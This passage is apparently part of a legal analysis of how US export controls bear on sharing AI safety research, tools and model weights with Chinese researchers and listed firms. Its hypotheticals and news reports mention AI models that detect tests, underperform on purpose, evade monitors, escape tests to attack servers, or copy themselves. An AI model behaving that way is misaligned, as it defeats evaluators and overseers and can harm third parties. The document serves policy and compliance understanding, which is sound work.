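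The apology did not satisfy CAST. In April 2026 The Wire China reported that CAST still refused to count papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 as academic achievements when it assessed scientists' work. Chinese researchers stood to lose whether or not they submitted. According to an analysis cited in the article, China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS the year before, and Tsinghua had replaced Google as the largest contributor. One scientist who had helped run the conference's peer review said that many of his peers would not submit, for fear that officials would consider it "politically incorrect". Another was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different regions and companies with different constraints.

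These accounts predate the May submission deadline, so they describe intentions and do not show how many Chinese papers NeurIPS lost. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with smaller gatherings in Atlanta and Paris. Joint work between Chinese and American researchers was shrinking well before the handbook appeared. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that their AI collaboration peaked in 2019. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that he was very careful in dealing with Chinese counterparts, even though all his research is in the public domain. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," he said.

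## Open conferences, closed workshops and official talks

The San Francisco team also considered presenting its test in a closed room to thirty invited guests, some of them from Chinese companies and institutes. The same talk at an open conference would count as published, and a Huawei engineer could attend. Under § 734.7(a)(3) in the eCFR text, information is published if someone makes it available through "unlimited distribution" at a conference, meeting, seminar, trade show or exhibition that is "generally accessible to the interested public".

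### What makes a gathering open

The current text does not explain those words. The best guide is the old official answers that BIS removed from the EAR in 2016.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has said that a scientist needed no licence to speak at a prestigious international conference about technology that required one for every country except Canada. It considered the conference open, although the organisers admitted only applicants they judged to be leaders in the field, some of them foreigners. Attendees could take notes but could not record the talks.

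BIS said that a conference is open only if attendees may make some personal record of it, though not necessarily a recording. This is presumably because people who cannot take notes cannot easily pass on what they hear. A workshop could therefore collect phones at the door and still be open, but not if it also collected notebooks.

BIS still accepts a registration fee that is reasonably related to costs. Its old answer also required the fee to reflect an intention that all interested and qualified people could attend. BIS told a company that taught proprietary courses on machine tools that its classes were subject to the EAR, though they might conceivably qualify as an open seminar. For that, the fee would have to reflect the cost of holding the seminar, "not of producing the data". An AI company that charges customers thousands of dollars for a one-day seminar on its testing methods would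 probably not meet this condition.

The organisers may also limit attendance. The regulation in force until 2016 allowed this if they admitted people in the order they applied or chose them for their technical competence. NeurIPS has sometimes allotted places by lottery. That meets neither condition, but it gives every applicant the same chance, so BIS would have little reason to object.

The rule concerns who can hear the talk, not how the organisers choose the speakers, so a committee may reject nine papers out of ten. A separate provision on submissions allows authors to send their papers to the committee.

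These answers interpret an older text, which referred to "technically qualified" members of the public. An organiser of an invitation-only conference who relies on them today is probably right but takes some risk. The risk is greater if the organiser turns people away for reasons unrelated to expertise, such as nationality or employer.

At an open conference, the exclusion covers whatever a speaker tells the whole session, including answers to questions. Suppose someone in the audience asks why the team's test uses so few training examples, and the speaker describes failed attempts that the team never wrote up. The speaker has now published that information and can email it to Zhipu the next day. Explaining it privately in the corridor afterwards would not publish it, because telling one person is not unlimited distribution.

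Online events can qualify too. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced an online discussion on 23 November that was open to public registration. An American panellist at such an event may discuss a new evaluation method in detail without checking whether anyone is watching from China.

### The formats that safety researchers use

A workshop with an application form closely resembles the conference that BIS called open. The talks should count as published if the organisers choose applicants for their expertise, charge little and let them take notes, but they do not if the form includes a promise of confidentiality. Organisers often describe an event as "invitation-only" without saying whether outsiders could have applied, so a speaker with sensitive material should ask.

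The International Dialogues on AI Safety are harder to bring within the rule. Since October 2023, the series has gathered senior Chinese and Western scientists, including Turing Award winners, for private discussions in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Scientists can attend only by invitation. Anyone may read and explain the joint statement that the group publishes after each meeting, but an American should treat remarks made in the room as private.

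Much of what the scientists discuss needs no exclusion, because it concerns principles. At the 2024 Beijing meeting that BAAI helped to organise, for example, they considered ruling out systems that copy themselves without permission. An American who illustrated this with an unpublished EAR99 test would not have needed a licence then. BAAI is now on the Entity List, so showing it the same test would require one.

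Track II talks are unofficial meetings between experts and former officials, where each side can test ideas without committing its government. Brookings and Tsinghua University have held such talks on AI and national security since 2019. Many Track II meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

The Chatham House Rule lets participants repeat what was said but not identify who said it, so it would not by itself make an open meeting closed. An off-the-record rule probably would, if it stops listeners from repeating the content at all. The distinction has no legal effect for most Track II meetings, because the public cannot attend them anyway. Minutes that don't name speakers will not help if BIS later asks what an American told a guest from a listed firm, so a careful speaker keeps a private note.

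People speak more freely about failures when the meeting is small and nobody may quote them, but these restrictions also take the meeting outside the legal protection of § 734.7(a)(3).

Holding a closed meeting is not an offence, however, because the EAR do not regulate meetings. They treat disclosures at a closed meeting much like those in a private email. Speakers can repeat anything already public, discuss matters that are not technology, and give new EAR99 details to guests from unlisted organisations, subject to the usual checks on use.

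BIS once advised a professor who was about to host a Chinese expert on engineered ceramics and wanted to share unpublished university results. BIS thought the professor probably did not need a licence, since the results came from fundamental research. It offered to put the professor in touch with government scientists, and said the professor should assume the visitor would "be debriefed later about anything of potential military value". That is still a reasonable assumption for an American to make about a closed meeting, whether or not the law requires a licence.

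### A day in a closed room

Suppose the San Francisco team accepts an invitation to a one-day workshop in Singapore. The organisers have picked thirty guests and apply the Chatham House Rule. The guests include a Tsinghua professor, a British biologist, and engineers from DeepSeek and Zhipu. Of the two companies, only Zhipu is on the Entity List. Nobody knows of any link to weapons work or military intelligence.

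| Time | Agenda item | Does the American need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| 9.30 | An American professor explains a published paper on models that recognise tests | No |
| 10.30 | The guests discuss which test results should stop a release | No, if they keep to principles |
| 11.30 | The team presents its unpublished method | Yes, because the Zhipu engineer is in the room |
| 13.00 | Over lunch, a team member tells the DeepSeek engineer about failed attempts | No |
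| 14.00 | The team shows transcripts from its biological test | Yes for the Chinese guests, if the transcripts explain how to make a listed toxin |
| 15.00 | The Zhipu engineer presents an unpublished Chinese test | Not to listen, but perhaps to suggest improvements |
| 16.00 | The guests draft a public statement | No, if the discussion keeps to what the statement will contain |
| 17.00 | The team gives the Tsinghua professor its test code | No |

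The 11.30 session causes the most trouble because one of its thirty guests, a Zhipu engineer, triggers the licence requirement. As with an email to Zhipu, the team could post its report online first or give only general advice. It could also ask the organisers to exclude the engineer from the session, which would be lawful but rather insulting.

If the team knows that Zhipu's engineer will use the method at work, Zhipu is the end user, even if the engineer says they have come in a personal capacity. The engineer's argument has some basis, because the Entity List names Zhipu and not its staff. The same reasoning applies to conversations over lunch. The team member may talk to DeepSeek's engineer, but not if they know that this engineer will pass the details to Zhipu, or if Zhipu's engineer is listening.

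At 14.00 the British biologist may be able to see material that cannot be shown to the Chinese guests, because BIS relaxes some biological controls for Australia Group members. The team would do better to leave the transcripts in San Francisco, because taking a file with a toxin protocol to Singapore is an export even if nobody opens it.

The location matters more for foreign speakers. If the biologist developed an unpublished method in Britain without American technology, explaining it in Singapore is generally outside the EAR. Explaining it in San Francisco might not be, because the EAR also cover foreign items that are in the United States. An American host who moves the workshop to the United States to simplify matters could therefore make things harder for European guests.

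Organisers can avoid most of these problems by sending employers a guest list a few weeks ahead and asking each speaker what is new in the talk. Participants would still have to judge for themselves what to discuss over lunch.

### Standards work

The rules are more permissive when a closed meeting is held to write a technical standard. Engineers from competing companies have to explain their methods to each other before they can agree on a standard. After BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, some American companies held back at such meetings because they were unsure what they could say in front of Huawei's engineers. Huawei was a major contributor to mobile network standards, so this gave it more influence.

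BIS issued a rule in June 2020 allowing Americans to release certain technology to Huawei without a licence to develop a standard within a standards organisation. The rule covered EAR99 technology and technology controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. In September 2022 BIS extended the permission to other listed organisations, added software and some encryption items, and replaced the reference to standards organisations with a broader term, "standards-related activity". It revised the provisions again in July 2024.

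BIS now lists information and software for a standards-related activity, "as described in § 734.10", as not subject to the EAR, which goes further than a permission. Standards-related activity covers developing, adopting or applying a voluntary standard, provided that the participants intend to publish the result.

AI safety work can fit this description. The standards bodies ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI that includes American and Chinese experts. If the committee decided to write a standard for detecting models that underperform on purpose, the San Francisco team could explain its unpublished method there with Zhipu's engineers present. The method is EAR99, a kind of technology that even the narrow rule of 2020 allowed. ISO sells many of its standards, but that should not matter because the current definition of "published" sets no price limit.

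The exclusion may not cover a toxin protocol, because the earlier rules left out most of the control list. It also would not cover advice to Zhipu on fixing its own chatbot, since that would not develop a standard, even if an engineer gave the advice during a break in a committee meeting.

Less formal efforts are harder to judge. If five American and Chinese companies agree to write a common testing protocol and post it online, they have a fair claim to the exclusion, because the definition does not appear to require an official committee. A working group that meets for two years without producing a draft has a weaker claim. Companies that want to rely on § 734.10 should at least write down at the start what standard they mean to develop and where they will publish it.

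Standards work is slow, and it suits settled methods better than warnings about recent failures. It may still be the best available way to share unpublished safety methods with listed firms, and it has some political appeal. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a model for AI talks at this stage and thought standards, principles and guidelines were a more realistic subject.

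### The dialogue between the two governments

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to talk directly about AI risks. On 20 September, during trade talks in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

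Bessent described the outcome more firmly. The Hong Kong business daily 信報財經新聞 reports in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* that he told CNBC he and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an emergency hotline. He wanted the two sides to share a view of the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control and non-state actors who use AI in cyberattacks. His example was an attack by runaway agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which he blamed on OpenAI's management.

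President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed that week. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, wrote on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A day later, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two sides would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November. The White House's announcement called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

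Analysts had modest hopes for November. At a Brookings discussion in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested technical exchanges on subjects such as testing systems that behave differently when they recognise a test, which the San Francisco team studies. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the governments would begin with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. China Daily does not report either of them discussing export rules, but Chan's starting point is also the easiest legally.

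By 10 November, Bessent expected that the Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue and that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more guarded the same day, saying in IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) that officials had held conversations "at a technical level" and that there was nothing to announce.

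Trump and Xi met on 19 November. It is unclear whether a separate round of the dialogue took place that month, and public accounts of the summit report no result from one. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives AI one sentence, in which Xi calls for more communication and coordination on its safety risks. The agreement Bessent announced afterwards concerned the armed forces. He said both presidents wanted humans involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round only as scheduled for November. Abiri welcomed the incident channel as a first step but pointed out that it works only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wanted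 the governments to discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the summit that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

### Company information in official talks

Most serious incidents will start inside a company, so the governments will need company information to warn each other. An American lab that reports an incident to its own government in Washington is not exporting anything. The legal question arises when an American official, or a company engineer accompanying the official, passes the information to the Chinese side. Section 734.3(b) has no exclusion for diplomacy.

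Many alerts would not need a licence. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and begins attacking servers in Shanghai. A message giving the time, the agent's addresses and advice to disconnect certain machines contains little or no technology. An explanation of how the agent got out might be technology, but it would usually be EAR99, and the American side could send it to an ordinary Chinese ministry without a licence. The allowance for vulnerability disclosure would help if the message also described the security flaw the agent exploited.

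If the Chinese officials in the channel worked for military intelligence, § 744.22 would restrict even EAR99 material, and a company employee who briefed them could need a licence under § 744.6.

More detailed material would need another legal basis, most likely Licence Exception GOV (§ 740.11 of the EAR). This exception covers certain exports by US government agencies, and some that others make for them or in support of cooperative arrangements with foreign governments. Because the exception has conditions and little is public about the September arrangement, a company should not assume that it covers files sent directly to Beijing. The company could ask the agency running the channel to send the files or to confirm the legal basis in writing. Licence Exception ACE is less useful because it generally excludes government users in China.

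The hardest case is a warning that a firm on the Entity List needs. Suppose an American lab discovers why a certain training method makes models evade their monitors, and learns that Zhipu is using it. The lab tells the US government, which tells a Chinese ministry, which would naturally tell Zhipu. If the explanation is unpublished American technology and everyone knows it is going to Zhipu, then Zhipu is the end user, and a licence exception is unlikely to help.

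The lab could publish the explanation, which would solve the legal problem within minutes. But while an incident is under way, attackers might learn from the publication how to cause another. The US government could spare the lab that choice by issuing a licence in advance for warnings sent through the channel, limited to what the recipient needs to contain the incident. BIS can grant such a licence despite the presumption of denial, without changing Zhipu's entry.

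## Open-source safety tools and openly released model weights

Besides written warnings, safety researchers want tools they can run, such as a test program or a trained model that screens harmful requests. The eCFR text of § 734.7 covers software too, so posting the San Francisco team's test code takes it outside the EAR, just like the report. But code may contain encryption, for which BIS has a further rule, and it usually comes with a licence, which might restrict redistribution.

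### What a project maintainer must do

For most safety tools, the maintainer only has to post the source code where anyone can get it, without registering the project with BIS, classifying it or checking who downloads it. Later changes become public as soon as the maintainer adds them to the project's public repository, the online folder that holds its files and their history.

As with the toxin answers, publication removes even material on the control list from the EAR. The program that launches the model's attacks falls under 4D004 while it is private. If the team posted it publicly, it would no longer be subject to the EAR, though no responsible lab would post it.

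Encryption code needs a few more checks under § 742.15(b):

1. The maintainer finds out whether the code falls under ECCN 5D002 at all. The entry is mainly about keeping data confidential, so code that only signs a test log, to prove that nobody has altered it, generally does not count.
2. If the code does fall under 5D002 but uses standard encryption, posting the source code is enough. According to BIS, the code is still publicly available if its owner charges a royalty on commercial products that others develop from it.
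3. If the code uses "non-standard cryptography", roughly a method that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has published, the maintainer must email its web address to BIS and to the government's encryption coordinator. The exclusion depends on this notice, so the maintainer should send it no later than the moment of posting. A new email is due if the address changes, but not for each update at the same address.
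4. A compiled version, which a computer can run directly, is outside the EAR if it is publicly available and its source code has met these conditions.

The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* summarizes the requirements for open-source projects. The source code must be public, and it must either implement standard, publicly available cryptography or be covered by an email notice.

BIS used to require the email for all public encryption source code, but it dropped the requirement for code that uses standard methods, as the legal note *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements* explains. BIS's *Encryption items NOT Subject to the EAR* doesn't mention the change and still describes public source code as outside the rules "once the email notification per section 742.15(b) is sent". The regulation takes precedence over that page, though a cautious maintainer can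 still send the email without harm. Many older projects also carry a notice citing a licence exception for public encryption code, § 740.13(e). That paragraph is now empty, as eCFR's *§ 740.13 Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)* shows.

An evaluation framework that reaches a model over an ordinary secure web connection uses standard encryption, so its maintainer doesn't need to send an email. The rule matters more to people who work on verification. A group might invent a way to prove how a company trained a model while keeping the weights hidden. Because the group's program conceals data, it may fall under 5D002, and because the method is new, it could count as non-standard. Publishing the mathematics first should prevent that, but sending the email is easier than arguing that the method is standard.

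### Four safety tools and their licences

Inspect is a framework for running evaluations from the UK government's AI Security Institute. A researcher specifies the questions, the tools the model may use and how to score its answers, and Inspect runs the test and keeps a log. Anthropic built Petri on Inspect. In Petri, one model plays users and simulates tools to elicit bad behaviour from the model under test, and another model scores the transcripts.

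Guard models screen the messages going into or out of a chatbot. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy from the developer and checks whether a message breaks it, so the developer can change the policy without retraining the model. Meta's Llama Guard classifies messages as safe or unsafe according to a list of harms.

| Tool | Maker | What it consists of | Licence | Conditions on passing on a copy |
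|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Code | MIT | Keep the copyright and licence notice |
| Petri | Anthropic | Code | MIT | Keep the copyright and licence notice |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | Model weights | Apache 2.0 | Include the licence and mark changed files |
| Llama Guard | Meta | Model weights | Meta's own Llama licence | Include the licence, which carries an acceptable-use policy |

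Inspect, Petri and gpt-oss-safeguard are released under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences let anyone use, change, sell and share the tools, and neither limits who may receive them. All three tools therefore count as published, and a listed firm may download them. Inspect comes from Britain, so parts of it might fall outside the EAR even if they were unpublished. Americans also contribute to it, however, and whether their contributions fall outside the EAR depends on publication.

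### Licence terms that restrict dissemination

The test in section 734.7 is whether the owner has restricted "further dissemination", which means passing the file on. Most unusual licence terms instead limit what people do with the file, which is a different matter.

A "copyleft" licence such as the GPL places a mild condition on distribution, since anyone who distributes a changed version of the program must also offer its source code. This condition lets more people get the code, so BIS would have no reason to object.

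Acceptable-use policies are more common in AI. Meta's policy for its Llama models forbids uses such as weapons work, but anyone who accepts the licence may give a copy to anyone else, provided the licence goes with it. Someone who builds a weapon with the model breaks the licence, but the model has still reached the public without restrictions on passing it on. The royalty rule in § 742.15(b), which covers only encryption, supports this reading by analogy, because BIS accepts there that an owner can control commercial production and still have made the code public.

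The online essay *The Open Weight Paradox* goes further and argues that every open-weight model, including Llama, automatically qualifies as published. That claim is too broad, since companies write their own licence terms and change them. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that has surveyed these licences, advises readers to check the licence for the exact version they plan to use.

The same distinction between limits on use and limits on dissemination settles most no-competitor clauses. A tool should still count as published if its owner forbids people to use it to build a rival product, but probably not if the owner forbids them to give it to a rival.

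A lab might try to avoid violating export rules by forbidding users to share its tool with anyone in China. That clause restricts dissemination, so the lab would lose the exclusion. If a listed firm then downloaded the tool from the lab's public web page, the lab might have made an unlicensed export. The MIT licence, which has no such restriction, would have been safer.

Meta's license for Llama 4 grants no rights to people who live in the European Union or companies based there. A lab could copy this for China, withholding copyright permission from Chinese users without forbidding anyone to send them the file. BIS does not treat copyright as a restriction, so the lab could argue that the model was still published. An official could reasonably answer that a file offered to everyone except Chinese users is not available to "the public". A lab would be safer leaving the clause out than relying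 on winning that argument.

On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, some owners require users to give their name and accept the licence before downloading a model's weights. The owner can approve everyone automatically or review each request by hand. As with other sites that require registration, only automatic approval clearly leaves the weights open to the public. The restriction matters less if the licence lets approved users post copies elsewhere, because once one of them posts a copy on an open site, the public can get the weights with the owner's prior permission.

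Other developers have released weights without restricting who can download them. A 2024 report by NTIA, a telecommunications agency that is also part of the Commerce Department, describes how the French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent. BitTorrent users pass files directly to one another, so no single party controls distribution. Section 734.7 covers public dissemination "in any form", so such a release qualifies as published even without a web page.

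Weights that go only to vetted researchers are not published, even if the lab charges nothing and admits hundreds of people. A lab may have good reason to vet, for instance if its model can help people break into computers, but listed organisations then cannot join the programme on the same terms as everyone else.

### Private help with a public tool

Publishing a tool excludes only the published files from the export rules, not whatever else the maintainers know about it. If the San Francisco team posts its code under the MIT licence and a Zhipu engineer reports that the scoring step crashes, the exclusion doesn't cover unpublished knowledge that the team shares in a private reply.

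As with questions about the report, the team may explain the public code privately but may not privately share findings it never published. Most open-source projects have a public page where users report problems and maintainers answer them, so the team can easily avoid this limit by replying there, which publishes the answer. The team can also review code changes proposed by Zhipu's engineers, since receiving the code needs no licence and the reviewers' comments are public.

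If the team instead emails Zhipu a private fix, the corrected version is new, unpublished software. BIS has a licence exception for bug fixes, § 740.13(c), but it covers only corrections to software that the exporter has lawfully sent to the same recipient, and the fix may not add functions. The exception would help a lab that had a licence to send a controlled hacking test to a Chinese bank and later found an error in the test. It would not cover a fix for Zhipu, because licence exceptions do not apply to a listed firm unless its entry allows them. The team should add the fix to the public version and tell Zhipu to download it.

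Open-weight releases leave even more unpublished. IntuitionLabs notes that a developer can publish a model's weights without its training code. Anyone may download gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, but an OpenAI engineer would need a licence to share unpublished details of its training privately with Zhipu.

The riskiest arrangement is a closed repository that a listed firm, such as Zhipu, can log in to. Developers often work in a closed repository and publish finished versions every few weeks. Unpublished material builds up there between releases, so the team would need a licence to give Zhipu access, even if it calls the project open source. A joint project with a listed firm therefore has to do its daily work in public.

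The team may be able to offer a listed firm a private test without handing it over. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley explains that BIS has long held that a company does not export software by hosting it on an American server for foreigners to use, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The team could therefore run its test on its own server against a model that Zhipu makes available online, then send back the scores. Zhipu would see the questions, so the team would have to leave out any that contain technology. The rule of November 2026 narrows BIS's position, but it is aimed at data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power, and this test would use very little. The team would still want a lawyer's advice first, since explaining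 the scores could easily lead to explaining the method.

### Whether weights are software or technology

Model weights do not fit neatly into either category, software or technology. BIS defines software as a program, and weights are numbers that do nothing until a program uses them. They look more like information necessary for using the model, which would make them technology. BIS took that view in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), often called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule described AI models as software programs but classified their weights under ECCN 4E091, where E stands for technology.

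Whether model weights count as technology or as compiled programs makes no difference for open weights, because the published-information exclusion covers both. It can matter for closed weights inside a laboratory, because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not compiled programs.

### The control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, was the first BIS rule to control model weights themselves. ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, and exporters needed a licence to send them to any country. BIS would presume denial of licence applications for China. Weights trained abroad on American chips could also fall under the rule. BIS was mainly worried about theft and diversion, because anyone who obtained the weights could immediately copy them around the world.

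An "operation" is a single multiplication or addition, and BIS showed how to count them. A model layer that connects *I* inputs to *O* outputs has *N* = *I* × *O* weights. Passing one piece of training data forwards through the layer takes 2*N* operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights, takes another 4*N*, so training on *D* pieces of data takes 6*ND* operations. If the same formula held for a whole model with a trillion weights, training would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read.

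A company could not avoid the controls by using little computation to train a new model on the output of a model that had taken far more. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the operations used to generate that data also counted. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the operations used to train it counted too.

BIS then made two exclusions. The first excluded published weights from the entry "in accordance with § 734.7", which is the clearest official statement that the ordinary test for published information applies to model weights. This exclusion also covered models derived from published ones, unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the figure used in the second exclusion, whichever was higher.

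The second exclusion exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one. BIS would estimate how many training operations a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the most capable published model on a range of common benchmarks. Any closed model trained with fewer operations was outside the entry. BIS reasoned that no one would have reason to steal such a model when a better one was free.

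The threshold would therefore have risen each time anyone, in any country, released a stronger open model. The 2026 commentary *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* lists DeepSeek's V4-Pro as an MIT-licensed model with weights on Hugging Face, and rates it "frontier-class" on long coding tasks but behind the leaders on hacking tests. Under the second exclusion, a release like that by a Chinese company could have loosened US controls on American companies.

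### From non-enforcement to repeal

Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The entry stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for the next eighteen months. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), decided on 12 May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the rule was still legally in effect and that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

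BIS formally rescinded the regulations behind the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster confirms that this removed ECCN 4E091. Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists the other provisions on weights that BIS removed, including the rule on weights trained abroad and the definition of "model weights". BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, but the change is already in force. Copies of the control list from the summer of 2026 still include ECCN 4E091.

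No ECCN currently lists model weights, so the unpublished weights of a general-purpose model are most likely EAR99, like a lab's unpublished evaluation guide. Under the control list, an American company could therefore send its most valuable closed model to an unlisted Chinese developer without a licence, unless the company knew of a prohibited use. The company has strong commercial reasons not to, and BIS could stop it with an is-informed letter. The new rule focuses on access to the chips a Chinese developer needs to train its own model.

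The repeal does not weaken the position of open weights, because BIS's first exclusion applied the existing § 734.7 to weights rather than creating a new right, and § 734.7 is still in force. But the regulations no longer contain BIS's explicit confirmation that § 734.7 applies to weights, so a lawyer who wants to cite it has to go back to the 2025 rule.

### Does the exclusion make controls on weights pointless?

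An American lab needs a licence to email Zhipu an unpublished testing guide, but it can post a complete model on Hugging Face without one. Zhipu may then download the weights, retrain them and build products on them. *The Open Weight Paradox* calls the 2025 control "largely symbolic", mainly because of gaps like this.

The harm can also last, since developers cannot recall released weights. In the 2025 rule, BIS added that people who hold the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons.

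This criticism is partly unfair to the 2025 rule, which was meant to keep secret weights from leaking, not to stop companies from giving weights away. Such a control can be worthwhile as long as the closed models are well ahead. The commentary on DeepSeek makes this point about Claude Mythos, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking skills. It argues that such a restriction works only while the model keeps a meaningful lead over the best open alternative and the White House keeps up informal pressure, and it expects neither to last long. If so, controls on weights delay Chinese firms by some months. That could be enough time to repair the software that a new model can attack, but the controls would not keep an ability from those firms for good.

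Defenders of open weights reply that the exclusion's benefits justify its risks. BIS itself gave their main arguments in 2025. Small research groups that cannot afford to train large models can study safety and trustworthiness on open ones, and outsiders can assess a model's risks without asking its developer. BIS concluded that "for now" the benefits outweighed the risks, leaving room to change its position. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that 77 companies and organisations signed a letter in 2026 asking Washington to avoid broad or premature restrictions on open-weight models. Companies that build on free models have an interest in keeping them free, but whatever their motives, an American ban would not remove DeepSeek's weights from the internet.

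Sharing safety tools is a weaker reason to publish the most powerful weights than it may seem. Inspect and Petri are code, so a control on weights would not apply to them. Guard models must use little enough compute to run on every message, so they can be small, and a threshold based on the number of operations used in training would rarely cover them. The US could restrict the largest open models and still let every listed firm in China download gpt-oss-safeguard.

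The better argument for open weights is that they allow scrutiny. The San Francisco team's test includes a brief round of training on correct answers, which outsiders can repeat only if a model's weights are available or its developer lets customers train it further. With open weights, researchers in Beijing and Boston can run the same test on the same model and compare results without either group asking for access. A model somewhat behind the frontier is good enough for checking whether the method works, but only the developers of the strongest closed models, or people they give access to, can find out whether those models are hiding something.

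## Joint university research and the fundamental research exclusion

If a university group in Boston and another in Beijing run the same test on the same open model, they will want to discuss their work for months before they publish. During that time, § 734.7 protects only the manuscripts, datasets and similar work they submit to each other. A separate exclusion for fundamental research, § 734.8, covers most of the other information they share.

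### What § 734.8 protects

BIS defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community". The researchers must also not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology or software that arises during or results from such research is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it.

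Under § 734.8(b), BIS treats researchers as intending to publish a result to the extent that they are free to publish it without restriction. A professor can therefore probably describe a failed experiment to a partner at Tsinghua even if the paper leaves it out, because the professor is free to publish it. The exclusion stops applying when a researcher, institution or company decides to keep the result restricted or proprietary.

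| | Published (§ 734.7) | Fundamental research (§ 734.8) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Anything unclassified that the public can get, whatever its origin | Only what the research itself produces |
| When protection starts | On release, or on submission of a manuscript meant for publication | As soon as the result exists |
| Conversation about results that nobody has released | Not covered | Covered |
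| What ends it | Probably nothing, once the public has the information | A decision to keep the result secret |

The exclusion does not cover what researchers bring into a project. If a company lends a university a private program that launches a model's attacks and falls under 4D004, the program stays controlled unless the company intends to publish it. The researchers may tell a Chinese partner what they learned from running it, as long as they don't reveal how it works, but they would need a licence or an exception to send the partner a copy.

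### Publication vetoes and other contract terms

Universities usually lose the exclusion through a contract. The table applies § 734.8 to terms that a sponsor might propose.

| Term | Are the results still excluded? |
|---|---|
| The sponsor may delay the paper briefly to file a patent | Yes |
| The sponsor may check that the paper does not reveal secrets it supplied | Yes |
| The sponsor may comment, and the authors decide what to change | Yes |
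| The sponsor may refuse permission to publish | No |
| The sponsor may remove results that embarrass it | No |
| A federal agency must approve the paper, or bars foreigners from the work | Not until the researchers have met the agency's conditions and are free to publish |
| The parties promise to obey US export laws | Yes |

A university that accepts a sponsor's veto over publication loses the exclusion, even if the sponsor never uses the veto. If the sponsor later gives it up, the results qualify from then on. Only proprietary and national security restrictions count, so an ethics committee's order to remove participants' names does not affect the exclusion.

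The text is less clear about a contract that restricts only one dataset. The phrase "to the extent" in § 734.8(b) suggests that only the dataset loses protection, but the definition refers to restrictions on the research as a whole. A careful university would put the restricted work in a separate project.

Under a separate rule, federal agencies and federally funded research centres may review their scientists' papers through their usual system without the research losing the exclusion.

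### Company laboratories and work abroad

BIS does not limit fundamental research to universities, and its notes to § 734.8 mention companies. The San Francisco team needs its company's clearance before it can rely on the exclusion, as it does with a draft. A company that rarely publishes would have a weaker claim, because its results are not "ordinarily" published.

A company could also clear a subject in advance, for example by telling the team that it may publish whatever it finds about models that underperform on purpose. The export rules would then treat the team's daily findings much like a professor's. The permission would not cover how the company trained its unreleased model.

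The EAR's definition of fundamental research has no geographic limit, so a Boston professor who spends a term in Beijing can rely on § 734.8 for what the joint project produces there. The State Department's arms rules protect fundamental research only at universities in the United States, so a project that involves military data should not move abroad on the basis of the EAR alone.

### A joint project from proposal to paper

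Suppose the San Francisco team has posted its report and code. A professor in Boston and another at Tsinghua want to know whether the brief training stage uncovers a hidden ability or teaches the model the answers. An American charity funds their work, and its grant leaves them free to publish.

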